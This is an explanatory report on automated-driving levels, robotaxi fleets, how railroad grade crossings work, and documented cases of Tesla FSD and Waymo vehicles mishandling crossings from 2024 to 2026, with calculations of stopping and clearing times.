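# Safety regulation of self-driving vehicles and their failures at railroad crossings and in other rare situations

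## What is a self-driving vehicle, and who is responsible when it drives?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which a computer does some or all of the driving. The term covers two different products. One is the robotaxi, which passengers hail with a phone app and which has nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. The other is a privately owned car that steers, brakes and accelerates while its owner sits behind the wheel and watches the road. The best-known software for this is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

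Engineers tend to avoid the term "self-driving" because it covers different kinds of automation. The usual reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering association SAE International, lists the term as deprecated and sorts driving automation into six levels.

### The levels of driving automation

The levels depend on which parts of driving a person does and which the system does. Those parts include steering, controlling speed, and watching the surroundings and responding to them. They also include the "fallback," which is what has to happen when the system breaks down or reaches the limit of what it can handle.

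| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, takes over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
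| 4 | Does all the driving and the fallback, within set conditions | Nothing; anyone aboard is a passenger |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The main difference is between Levels 2 and 3. From Level 3 upward, SAE International calls the technology an automated driving system (ADS), because it does all of the driving while engaged. FSD is at Level 2, and a Waymo robotaxi is at Level 4.

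Suppose the Tesla and the Waymo each approach a red light and the software fails to detect it. In the Tesla, the driver is supposed to notice and brake. If the driver does, the error does not appear in any crash record. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car runs the light because the software failed to detect the signal and the human failed to catch the error. The human is still the driver, since SAE International defines each role by the design of the system and not by how well anyone performs it. The Waymo has no second check on board, because the passenger in the back has no duty to watch the road, so the software's error alone is enough to make the car run the light.

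An error rate that is acceptable at Level 2, where an attentive driver can correct the software's errors, may be unacceptable at Level 4. A good crash record with a supervising driver is also weak evidence of how well the same software would drive alone, because nobody outside the company knows how many errors the drivers caught.

The levels apply to features rather than vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. Tesla, for example, now runs robotaxis without a human driver in Austin, Texas, which are Level 4 if nobody has to stand ready to take over. A customer's Tesla with FSD engaged is at Level 2.

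### How the software makes a driving decision

A car is travelling down a city street at 30 mph. Thirty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped half in the lane, and a person waiting beside it may be about to cross.

A vehicle like Waymo's senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record colour and shape, so only they can show that a light is red or what a sign says, but they measure distance only indirectly and work poorly in glare and darkness. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed directly, even in rain or fog, but produces a coarse picture. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to produce a precise three-dimensional cloud of points by day or night, though heavy rain and fog scatter the pulses. The software matches the sensor data to a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, stop lines and signals, stored in the car, to work out which lane the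 car is in and where in that lane.

Perception then turns the raw data into a list of objects, such as a stationary van extending one metre into the lane and an adult standing facing the road. Prediction estimates what each object might do next. For example, the software might assign a 90% chance that the person stays still and a 10% chance that they step into the street (these figures are illustrative). Planning then compares the paths the car could take by scoring each one for safety, legality, comfort and progress.

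The planner should slow the car for even a 10% chance that someone will step into the road, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car braking firmly at 5 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop. At 15 mph it needs about 4.5 metres. Slowing early adds a few seconds to the trip and makes a sudden step into the road survivable. The planner chooses a lower speed and a wider berth, a controller turns that into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats within a fraction of a second with fresh data.

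This is a modular system, in which separate software handles each stage. Engineers can test each stage by itself, and after a crash they can check whether the perception software failed to detect a pedestrian or the prediction software was wrong about what the pedestrian would do. The weakness is that each stage relies on the information passed to it. If the perception software has no category for an unusual object, or discards a detail that would have mattered, the planner cannot recover the lost information.

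The alternative is a single neural network that engineers train to turn camera images directly into driving commands, mostly by having it imitate large amounts of human driving. Tesla has taken FSD in this direction, and its customers' cars rely on cameras, without lidar. Such a network has no hand-written interface where information can get lost, and it can pick up good driving habits that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But there may also be no line of code that amounts to "stop when the red lights flash". When the car makes a mistake, engineers have a harder time finding the fault, and the usual remedy, retraining with more examples, can change how the car behaves in other situations. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because developers can train several modules together or have a single network produce intermediate outputs that people can inspect.

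### Where a system's competence ends

No system on sale or for hire today is at Level 5, so they all have limits. Four terms describe those limits and what happens when a system reaches them.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including the roads, area, weather and time of day. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle built to run only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The limits of a domain can be unclear. A highway system that needs visible lane lines may get through a short faded stretch by following its map or the car in front, and prompt the human to take over only if the lines stay missing.

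A company can widen the domain as its system improves. Waymo did so within a single week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A permit can also restrict a vehicle to a smaller domain than it was designed for. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them but continued rides on ordinary streets.

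A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. For example, a Level 4 car with a failing computer switches to a backup, leaves the traffic lanes and parks. The driver is responsible for reaching this state at Level 2, but the system must do it unaided at Level 4. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, and the definition is broad. It requires a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and SAE International accepts both stopping in the current lane and returning to the depot. Whether stopping reduces the risk depends on where the car stops, and a railway track is one of the worst places.

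*Remote assistance* is advice from a person at a distance to a driverless vehicle that has met something it cannot handle. For example, a robotaxi stops in front of a large object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car that it can drive over it. The worker does not steer or brake, since doing so would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a remote assistant can give bad or late advice without being the driver.

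An *edge case* is a situation that is rare in driving data and that a system may not have been designed, trained or tested for, such as a power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stopped at intersections during such an outage, and of others stuck between railroad crossings. An edge case can occur well inside the operational design domain, on a mapped street in fine weather. Larger fleets also encounter rare situations more often. Waymo reported in an update to its safety figures that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million miles would happen about four times a week.

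### How many are on the road

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In November the company was carrying passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter).

Waymo's cars are spread unevenly across its service areas. At the start of September, Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 500 in Phoenix, where the service area is slightly larger (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). These figures are rough because Waymo does not publish a breakdown. Ride counts are more reliable because California requires operators to report them. The state's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September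 2026, or about 51,000 a day (cited in Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles by the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for not quite 9 million. These five areas make up the whole figure, so it excludes driverless miles in newer cities such as Houston and Dallas, and the true total must be somewhat higher. The term "rider-only" is slightly misleading because it covers all miles driven without a human driver, including those a car travels empty on its way to the next customer. Hubbard finds that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger.

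Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller than Waymo's. It had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres, about 2 million miles, by the end of September 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report on the company's quarterly results. Waymo's total is more than a hundred times larger, even though its count stops three months earlier. On September 3, Tesla began using the Cybercab, a two-seater it designed as a robotaxi, for rides in Austin. Other companies that run driverless taxis include Amazon's Zoox in the United States and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China.

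For every Waymo robotaxi, there are more than 400 Teslas whose owners can let the software, FSD, drive while they watch. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions worldwide for the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year. This figure includes people who bought the software outright, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars in its history, so roughly one in six of them has FSD. By that quarter, FSD was also available in nine European Union countries, with over 100,000 users, as 苏 reports.

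### Who answers for the driving

SAE International says its levels assign technical roles, not legal ones. The law varies by state and country, but it generally follows the levels. Up to Level 2, the person behind the wheel is the driver and is responsible for what the car does, both to the police and in court. The manufacturer can still be liable if a defect in the product, or a misleading description of what it could do, contributed to a crash. At Level 3, the system drives and the user may look away, but the user must respond when the system asks. A crash in the seconds between the request and the response can lead to a dispute over who was responsible. At Level 4, responsibility moves to the companies that operate the fleet, develop the driving system and make the vehicle. Waymo is both operator and developer, which makes responsibility fairly easy to assign. When California acted against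 Waymo in November, it changed the company's permit because there was no driver whose licence it could suspend. Responsibility will be harder to assign for privately owned cars. Stumpf reports that Tesla has told investors some owners will be able to use FSD without supervising it by the summer of 2027, in approved areas and only with its newest hardware. Tesla's software would drive such a car, but the owner would still have to keep its cameras clean and its tyres sound.

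## Why is a railroad crossing hard for an automated driver?

At a grade crossing, a road and a railway meet at the same level, and only the road vehicle can get out of the way. A train cannot steer, and its steel wheels grip the rails far less than rubber tyres grip a road. By the usual rule of thumb, a loaded freight train at 55 mph needs about a mile (1.6 km) to stop. US rules normally require at least 20 seconds of warning, in which time that train covers about 490 metres, so it may already be a kilometre too close to stop when the lights begin to flash.

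### How a crossing works

Passive crossings have only fixed signs and markings, such as the X-shaped crossbuck, so drivers must look for a train themselves. Active crossings also have lights, and often bells and gates, that an approaching train triggers.

Crossings usually detect trains with an electrical circuit in the track. *Engineered Treatments*, a chapter of the Federal Highway Administration's crossing handbook, explains how it works. Equipment at one end of a stretch of track puts a voltage across the rails, and a relay at the other end detects it. A train's wheels and axles short the circuit, which trips the relay and starts the warning. A broken rail also trips the relay, so this kind of fault causes a false warning rather than a missed train.

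*Grade Crossing Safety*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires at least 20 seconds of warning before a through train in normal operation reaches the crossing (section 234.225). Two red lamps flash alternately, each 35 to 65 times a minute. Where there is a gate, the arm must not start to fall until at least three seconds after the lights start, and must be horizontal at least five seconds before the train arrives.

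Many crossings give longer warnings. Some equipment measures a train's speed and times the warning to match, but simpler circuits start the lights when the train reaches a fixed point, so a slow freight train can keep them flashing for a long time. FHWA cites research in which a significant number of drivers tried to go around the gates once warnings exceeded 40 to 50 seconds. Software should handle long warnings better than people do, because it can wait indefinitely.

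A traffic light just beyond the tracks creates another hazard, since cars waiting at it can queue back across the rails. To deal with this, the crossing equipment can be linked to the traffic light so that it overrides the light when a train approaches and lets the queue drive off the tracks. Engineers call this preemption, and it is not possible where the road beyond the tracks has a stop sign instead of a light.

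Some crossings also have gates on the exit side. These come down after the entry gates, or stay up while sensors in the road detect a vehicle on the crossing. In a power failure, the entry gates fall and the exit gates rise so that nobody gets trapped.

Street-running light rail vehicles, or trams, share the road with cars, often without gates, and their rails may lie in a lane where cars can legally drive. A tram can stop far sooner than a freight train, though not as quickly as a car. The 20-second rule does not cover many tram lines, because it exempts urban rapid transit that has no connection to the general railroad system. Automated driving software has to distinguish tram tracks from freight crossings, because it could not drive down a tram street if it never stopped on rails, and it would be dangerous at a freight crossing if it treated all rails as ordinary paving.

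### How many crossings and collisions there are

The United States has about 212,000 grade crossings on about 140,000 miles of track, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing and Trespassing Research* (2020 or earlier). The proportion with active warnings varies by place. In Montana, a rural state, 63% of public crossings (856 of 1,353) are passive, according to the Montana Department of Transportation's *Montana Highway-Rail At-Grade Crossing Statistics* (2026). The state also has 1,656 private crossings, such as those on farm roads.

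US crossings had 2,264 collisions in 2024, with 263 deaths and 768 injuries, according to federal data in Operation Lifesaver's *Collisions & Casualties by Year*. The number of collisions has barely changed since 2021, when it was 2,154. KMIZ's *Train crossings continued to kill Missourians in 2025* reports more than 2,000 incidents, 268 deaths and 686 injuries for 2025. Abbott (2026), in *Don’t be a statistic*, reports 94 deaths by mid-July 2026. If complete, that count would be a marked improvement on 2025, but data for recent months are often incomplete.

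About one collision in nine is fatal, a very high rate for a road crash. Collisions are also rare at any one place. At the 2024 rate, each of the 212,000 crossings would average one collision about every 94 years.

These federal statistics cover only impacts between a train and a road user. They exclude cases where a car breaks through a gate but stops short of the train, or where the driver brakes at the last moment. They therefore exclude most of the errors that an automated system might make at a crossing.

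### What the driver has to do, and what can go wrong

A driver has to notice the crossing, work out whether a train is coming, and stop short of the tracks if one is. If no train is coming, the driver should enter only when there is room on the far side, and anyone caught on the tracks must get off them at once. Neumeister, Polinori and Sanchez-Badillo (2018) examined much of this task for the Federal Railroad Administration in *Automated Vehicles at Highway-Rail Grade Crossings*. They consulted carmakers, railroads and highway officials, and concluded that the automated-vehicle industry was not then focused on crossings.

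**Noticing the crossing.** Low sun can hide a crossbuck, and snow or wear can hide the markings on the road. The rails are easy to miss because they lie almost flush with the road surface. A system that does detect them can mistake the track for a narrow road, since it is a long, clear strip with two parallel edges. If the route turns just beyond the crossing, an error of a few metres in the car's estimated position could lead it to turn onto the track.

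Crossing lights are normally dark, whereas an ordinary traffic light always shows a colour unless its power has failed. A camera therefore cannot distinguish a crossing with no train from one with broken lamps. When a train comes, the side-by-side lamps light up one at a time, unlike the steady red light that is most common in city driving. At the slowest permitted rate, a full cycle takes 1.7 seconds, and a car at 23 mph travels almost 18 metres in that time. Software that waited for a whole cycle before identifying the signal would use up most of the car's stopping distance.

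The software also has to apply the right rule to a flashing red light. At an ordinary US junction, the light works like a stop sign, so a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. Software that applied this rule at a railroad crossing could stop, detect no cars coming from either side, and drive in front of a train. Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter to the US vehicle-safety regulator describing reports of Teslas passing warning signs and active gates with FSD engaged.

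A lowered gate gives a second chance to detect the danger, but its arm is thin. If the arm measures 10 centimetres from top to bottom and a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically (illustrative figures), neighbouring beams are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a single scan can miss the arm. Its red and white stripes and its lights help a camera detect it, but from a distance it fills only a few rows of pixels.

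Crossing equipment can also fail in ways that call for judgement. Federal rules distinguish between a warning with no train, a train with no proper warning, and a partial warning, such as one dead lamp or a gate that has not come all the way down. If the warning system fails to activate, the railroad can post flaggers, and trains may pass at normal speed if a flagger covers each direction of traffic. An automated car could therefore encounter dark lights, a raised gate and a person in an orange vest holding a paddle while a train approaches at normal speed.

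At a passive crossing, an automated car has to look for trains itself because no signal warns that one is coming. In 1998 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, described the motorist's task at these crossings as complex. A car that starts from rest and needs 4.5 seconds to cross must rule out any train that could arrive within that time. A 55 mph train travels about 110 metres in 4.5 seconds, so the car's sensors need a clear view at least that far along the track in both directions, and considerably farther to leave a safety margin. Trees and buildings often block the view. Where the road meets the railway at a sharp angle, the train may approach from behind and to one side of the car. Neumeister and colleagues also reported concern about trains made up of flatcars, which are low and can leave a gap where a sensor is meant to detect a solid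 wall.

The car has to find the right place to stop before the tracks, even when the painted stop line is worn or covered. A train is wider than its track, so stopping just before the rail is not enough. If the software places the stop line two metres too far forward, the front of the car may be in the train's path.

**Entering only if there is room beyond.** A truck ahead or a hill can hide the queue on the far side. Traffic may also be moving when the car enters and stop a second later. The safe rule is to wait until the far side already has an empty space longer than the car. The Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail & Highly Automated Vehicles* (2023) likewise states that automated vehicles should not start to cross unless they can move fully through.

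Many human drivers ignore this rule. *California Rail Safety Month Kicks off With Freight Train Press Ride-Along* (Rudick, 2026) includes a photograph of one who had stopped on the tracks in San Jose instead of waiting for space to clear. A neural network that learns to drive by imitating people will also learn from drivers like this one, unless its developers remove such examples or add a rule against the behaviour. But a car that follows a strict rule may hold up everyone behind it in heavy traffic, because other cars may keep filling the gap.

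### How much time there is

A car has enough time to deal with most crossings. For example, suppose it is approaching at 23 mph, or 10.3 metres per second, when the lights start to flash. The system takes half a second to respond, during which the car travels about 5 metres. The car then brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, a comfortable rate that US road designers use to calculate stopping distances. Braking takes 10.3²/(2 × 3.4), or about 16 metres, for a total of about 21 metres. A human who takes 2.5 seconds to react would need about 41 metres.

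If the car is less than 21 metres from the stop line when the lights start, it should carry on. Suppose the crossing is 10 metres long and the car is 5 metres long, so the car has to travel 15 metres past the stop line to get clear. From 21 metres away at a steady 23 mph, it would pass the stop line after about two seconds, before the gate arm is allowed to move, and be clear after about three and a half. The table gives the same calculation for higher speeds.

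| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to clear the tracks from that distance without braking |
|---|---|---|
| 23 mph | 21 m | 3.5 s |
| 35 mph | 44 m | 3.8 s |
| 50 mph | 85 m | 4.5 s |

At all three speeds, the car can either stop before the line or clear the tracks at least 15 seconds before the train arrives. At 50 mph, it might reach the gate just after the arm starts to fall, which leaves less room for error.

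A car that has stopped on the tracks also has time to leave if the road ahead is clear. Accelerating gently at 1.5 metres per second squared, it covers 15 metres in √(2 × 15/1.5), or about 4.5 seconds. Long trucks have a smaller margin. A 22-metre truck has to travel 32 metres to clear the same crossing, which takes about 11 seconds at 0.5 metres per second squared, more than half of the minimum warning.

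The calculation assumes a 20-second warning, a dry road and a free exit. A passive crossing gives no warning. Where the assumptions hold, an automated car can cross safely with ordinary reaction times and brakes. The danger comes from a blocked exit, or from software that fails to detect the signal or responds to it incorrectly.

### Why stopping is the wrong response on the tracks

Automated vehicles generally slow down or stop when something goes wrong. This makes sense on a city street, where a stopped car may annoy people and sometimes cause a rear-end collision, but other drivers can see it and steer around it. The minimal risk condition, a stable stop, is based on the same idea, that stopping reduces the danger.

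Stopping on a railway track is dangerous because the risk grows while the car stands still. Features that normally make an automated system cautious can therefore keep the car on the track. The software would usually stop the car if it could not identify an object ahead or if two sensors disagreed. A lowered exit gate looks like an obstacle that the car must not hit. The planner's rules may also prevent the car from reversing because there could be a vehicle behind it.

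Remote assistance may also take too long. If the lights start when the car is already stopped on the tracks, it may have as little as 20 seconds to get off them, and driving clear takes about 4.5 seconds. That leaves about 15 seconds for the software to detect the problem and request help, and for the remote worker to take the call, understand the video and send an answer. An experienced worker who was already watching could do this, but one who was busy with another car might not. The car therefore has to be able to leave the tracks without waiting for permission.

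The right action depends on where the car is. Before the stop line, a system that is unsure should stop and wait. Once any part of the car is in the train's path, it should keep moving until it is clear, and if the way ahead is blocked, it should reverse or use the shoulder. If there is no better way out, it should break through a gate, because a damaged gate is minor compared with a train collision, which is fatal about one time in nine. The experts whom Neumeister and colleagues consulted agreed that an automated vehicle should be allowed to break traffic laws when it predicts a severe collision. On November 17, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi that had stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego reversed through a lowered gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*.

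Programming a car to drive through barriers when it is on a railway is hard to do safely, because the car could also drive through them when it wrongly detects that it is on one. The software needs reliable information about the car's position before it switches to this rule. It also has to handle a computer or sensor failure halfway across, so the backup system must be able to drive for at least another few seconds before it parks. The simplest protection is to treat the crossing as a single manoeuvre and check that the exit is clear and the system is working properly before the car passes the stop line.

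### Which technical remedies could help

Federal rules require railroads to report crossings to a national inventory and update the entries periodically. A developer can load these locations into a car's map so the car can account for a crossing even if sun glare hides the sign. The map can also mark the area in which the car must not stop. If the map shows that a crossing has flashing lights but the cameras cannot find them, the car can slow down or stop before the crossing. This is probably the cheapest improvement available, and it would also help cars that rely on cameras alone. But a map cannot show whether a train is coming, and an inventory entry may be out of date or a few metres off.

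A robotaxi company can exclude a difficult crossing from its operational design domain, and Neumeister and colleagues report that developers expected to do this. To decide which crossings to exclude, companies could consult the plan each US state must have, which identifies high-risk crossings using factors such as past collisions, the number of trains and how far drivers can see. Avoiding crossings makes trips longer, and some towns may have no other route. This is also less useful for a privately owned Level 2 car, whose owner expects to drive anywhere, although the software could ask the driver to take over before the tracks.

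Microphones can help an automated vehicle detect a train, because locomotives normally sound a horn before a crossing and many crossings have bells. They are a useful addition to cameras because sound works around corners and in glare. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) wants automated vehicles to detect horns, bells and locomotive headlights, but it sets no required detection rate. Silence is weak evidence that no train is coming, since trains do not routinely sound their horns in quiet zones and some bells stop once the gate is nearly down. Traffic noise or a passing siren can also interfere with detection.

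**Warnings broadcast by the crossing.** The most detailed test results are for equipment that sends the crossing's status to the car by radio. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Rail Crossing Violation Warning* (2022) describes trials of a car and a heavy truck on an Ohio test track in October 2020. A roadside unit took the signal that sets off the crossing lights and broadcast it about ten times a second, along with a map of the approach. A computer in the vehicle compared the distance to the crossing with the distance needed to stop, and displayed a warning if the vehicle was going too fast. A braking robot then waited 2.5 seconds, to imitate a human, before applying the brakes.

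The system gave a warning every time a vehicle approached the active crossing too fast, and heavy rain did not change the results. In a separate test, the researchers stopped a vehicle on the tracks 30 times, and each time the display showed a warning to clear the crossing. That warning does not depend on detecting a train, so the driver would see it before the lights started.

The trials also exposed some limits. When the testers activated the signal late, with the vehicle travelling at 50 mph and only a quarter of the approach left, both the car and the truck stopped beyond the stop line. The system could only tell the driver to brake, but an automated driver would also need to consider whether to keep going. The position error along the road averaged between 1 and 2 metres for the car and about 4 metres for the truck, which matters if the computer has to work out whether the vehicle is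 on the tracks. The radio link had occasional gaps and dropped out on a slope where the vehicle had no line of sight to the roadside unit. The trials used simulated train signals and human drivers, so they show that the radio warning works but not how an automated car would use it.

A train can also broadcast its own position, which would suit passive crossings. In Virginia tests, drivers got 25 to 30 seconds of warning, or 35 to 40 seconds with a repeater at the crossing, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Connected vehicles (V2V and V2I)*. The tests supported the method for trains traveling at up to 35 mph, but more data are needed for faster trains.

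The agency lists both kinds of broadcast as not ready for deployment. Few vehicles can receive the messages, and the roadside version requires a large investment before anyone benefits. Railroads are also reluctant to put the equipment on trains, partly because they worry about liability if a message is wrong. Their existing safety system, Positive Train Control, does not solve the problem because it does not cover the whole network and cannot send a train's position to cars. For the next few years, automated cars will have to manage without a broadcast at almost every crossing, so developers should use broadcasts where they exist but not depend on them.

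Better camera detection is the remedy that would reach the most cars, since nearly all automated vehicles already have cameras. Little research has been published, and much of it addresses other problems. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) released *RailGoerl24*, a dataset of 12,205 video frames with 33,556 labelled people, but they filmed it from a rail vehicle to help driverless trains detect people on the track. *OSDaR23* (2023) is another dataset for driverless trains. Cars need footage filmed from the road towards the gates and lights. Tagiew and colleagues also note that public railway datasets are far behind those for roads.

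Two other projects come closer. *Intelligent Railroad Grade Crossing* (2024) provides a public set of labelled images from US crossings and combines three versions of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, to identify objects in them. *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (2026) pairs street-level panoramas of California crossings with federal collision records to test whether a crossing's history helps an AI model judge how safe it is. Those judgments could help a company decide which crossings to avoid, but they don't help a moving car detect whether the warning lights are on.

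The key measure for automated driving is how often a moving car fails to detect a lit signal or a lowered gate, at each distance and in each kind of weather. A good average score on clear photographs would not measure performance in the dangerous cases, which involve glare, dirt, rain or a partly hidden lamp.

Even a large fleet is slow to collect enough examples of flashing crossing lights. Suppose 20 trains a day use a crossing and the lights flash for 40 seconds each time. The lights are then on for 800 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so a car passing at random times would find them flashing about once in 108 trips. A developer could record thousands of trips over that crossing and still have only a few dozen examples with the lights flashing, when a mistake can be fatal.

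## What has gone wrong at railroad crossings?

The public record contains a dozen reasonably specific cases from May 2024 to November 2026, nine involving Teslas and three involving Waymo robotaxis. There are also several dozen shorter accounts on social media. Nobody died in the twelve cases, and a train touched a car in only one, breaking off its mirror. Most of the evidence is videos and personal accounts, because the companies hold the data on what the software detected and decided.

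### Tesla cases in 2024 and 2025

On May 8, 2024, Craig Doty II's Tesla approached a railroad crossing in Camden, Ohio, in heavy fog while a freight train was passing. The car did not slow down, then swerved at the last second and hit a safety barrier, according to The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in ‘full self-driving mode’ failed...*. The car's cameras recorded the crash, and a Tesla crash report listed its speed as about 60 mph in a 55 mph zone. Doty, who said Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged, accepted responsibility but believed the software was defective. He also said he had grown complacent because the software was usually more cautious than he was.

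The crossing lights were flashing several seconds before the impact, according to the letter published by the Office of Senator Markey. At 60 mph a car covers about 27 metres a second. If it responds within half a second and brakes firmly, it needs about 85 metres to stop, so the software had to detect the lights a little over three seconds before reaching the gate. Fog may have hidden them until it was too late. If so, the first mistake was driving at 60 mph when visibility was so short. According to Gizmodo (2024), Doty wrote on an owners' forum that this was the second time in six months that the car had driven at a passing train with FSD on. These reports include no video of the earlier occasion.

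Two other Teslas drove down the tracks. Jalopnik's *Tesla In 'Self-Drive Mode' Hit By Train After Turning Onto Train Tracks* describes one in Woodland, California, in 2024. Local police then warned drivers that "Autopilot is an assistance feature." Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, so this case may not have involved FSD. In Santa Monica in early 2025, a Tesla turned left onto train tracks, and its driver followed them to an exit and ran a red light to get away from an oncoming train.

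The only contact with a train happened in Sinking Spring, Pennsylvania, at about 5:30 a.m. on June 14, 2025. A Model 3 turned left onto the railway and went 40 to 50 feet (12 to 15 metres) along it. The driver and two passengers got out with their belongings. A few minutes later, a Norfolk Southern train passed on the adjacent track and knocked off the car's mirror. If the train had been on the car's track, it would have hit the car head-on or from behind.

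The evidence that software caused this crash is weak. The claim that the car was in self-driving mode comes from the driver, through the local fire commissioner, Jared Renshaw, and none of the reports gives a software version or data from the car. *Tesla on 'self-driving' gets stuck on train track and hit by train*, from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, cites local fire alerts that the Tesla had driven around a barrier. It adds that some Tesla drivers have blamed FSD for their own recklessness, but also that FSD sometimes tries to steer around construction barriers. Carscoops, a car news site, asked why the driver had not braked when the car first turned onto the rails. That is a fair question about the driver's attention, but it doesn't settle whether the driver or the software was steering. Driver inattention and a software error could both have contributed.

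In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi had trouble at a railroad crossing during a test ride. The rider said in a video on X that the Tesla employee in the front seat had to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). The summary doesn't include the car's speed or software version. The case matters because Tesla was preparing to run this service without anyone on board to intervene.

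### How NBC News investigated the problem

David Ingram of NBC News published the broadest investigation so far in September 2025. NBC interviewed six Tesla drivers who had experienced problems with FSD at crossings, and four of them supplied videos. NBC also found seven other videos online, the oldest from June 2023, and more than 40 accounts on social media. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings* calls these "40 recorded incidents", which makes them sound better documented than they are, since most were posts by owners.

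NBC also tried to reproduce one of the failures. Italo Frigoli, who lives in North Texas, said that his 2025 Model Y tried to drive through a nearby crossing in June as the lights flashed and the arms came down. The weather was clear and there was no other traffic. Frigoli slammed on the brakes, and NBC reviewed his video of the event. When a team from the network rode with him, the car again moved towards the tracks as the arms came down, and he again had to brake hard, according to SlashGear's *These Tesla Drivers Claim Their 'Full Self Driving' EVs Tried To Drive Onto Active Train Tracks*.

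This is better evidence than a forum post because journalists were there when the failure recurred. It is still a test of one car, and Carscoops pointed out that the arms were less than halfway down when the driver intervened, so the car might yet have stopped. However, the lights must flash for at least three seconds before the arms start to fall, so if the crossing was working properly, the software had already had more than three seconds to respond. Even careful tests on public roads tend to end before they show whether the software would have failed completely, because a supervising driver who waits to find out may end up in front of a train.

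In one of the videos, the car tries to drive through as the gate comes down, apparently because it is responding to a green traffic light beyond the crossing. A road junction just past the tracks puts two signals in the camera's view, and the software has to follow the nearer one. Some experts told NBC that Tesla may not have trained the software on enough examples of different crossings. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because cars seldom reach a crossing while its lights are flashing.

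The social media accounts vary widely in seriousness. *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025) recounts a Reddit post about a Model 3 that followed another car over a crossing on a green light. The gates came down while it was still crossing, and FSD stopped on the tracks with a train approaching. The owner's partner had to reverse into the gate to get clear. Another owner complained only that FSD had taken a rough crossing too fast and shaken the car.

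### Tesla cases in 2026

On March 8, 2026, Laushi Liu posted dashcam footage of a Model 3 driving through a lowered gate at 23 mph near West Covina, California. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* reports that FSD was on and that the car showed no sign of slowing for the gate, which was roughly level with its front cameras. The driver braked at about the moment of impact. The software version is unknown.

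The timing of the gate shows that the car had room to stop. The arm was already down when the car hit it, so if the lights met the federal rule, they must have been flashing for more than three seconds. At a steady 23 mph, the car was therefore more than 31 metres away when the flashing began, and it needed only about 21 metres to stop comfortably. The time the arm took to fall would have added to that margin.

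Because the driver reacted late, braking could have left the car on the crossing. If a driver travelling at 23 mph brakes firmly at the gate, at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops about 11 metres farther on. If the crossing is 10 metres long and the car 5 metres long, about 4 metres of the car are still on the crossing. Continuing at 23 mph would clear the crossing in about a second and a half. A supervising driver who can no longer stop before the tracks may therefore do better to keep going, although this is hard to remember just after a gate has hit the windscreen.

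Joshua Brown, a Tesla owner in Texas, went through a closed crossing in April. He told Storyful, an agency that collects and licenses online video, that he was stopped with the arm down, the lights flashing and a train in sight when the car accelerated by itself. Brown said he took a full second to react, then floored the accelerator. The arm struck the middle of his side window as the car went through, and he was shaken but unhurt.

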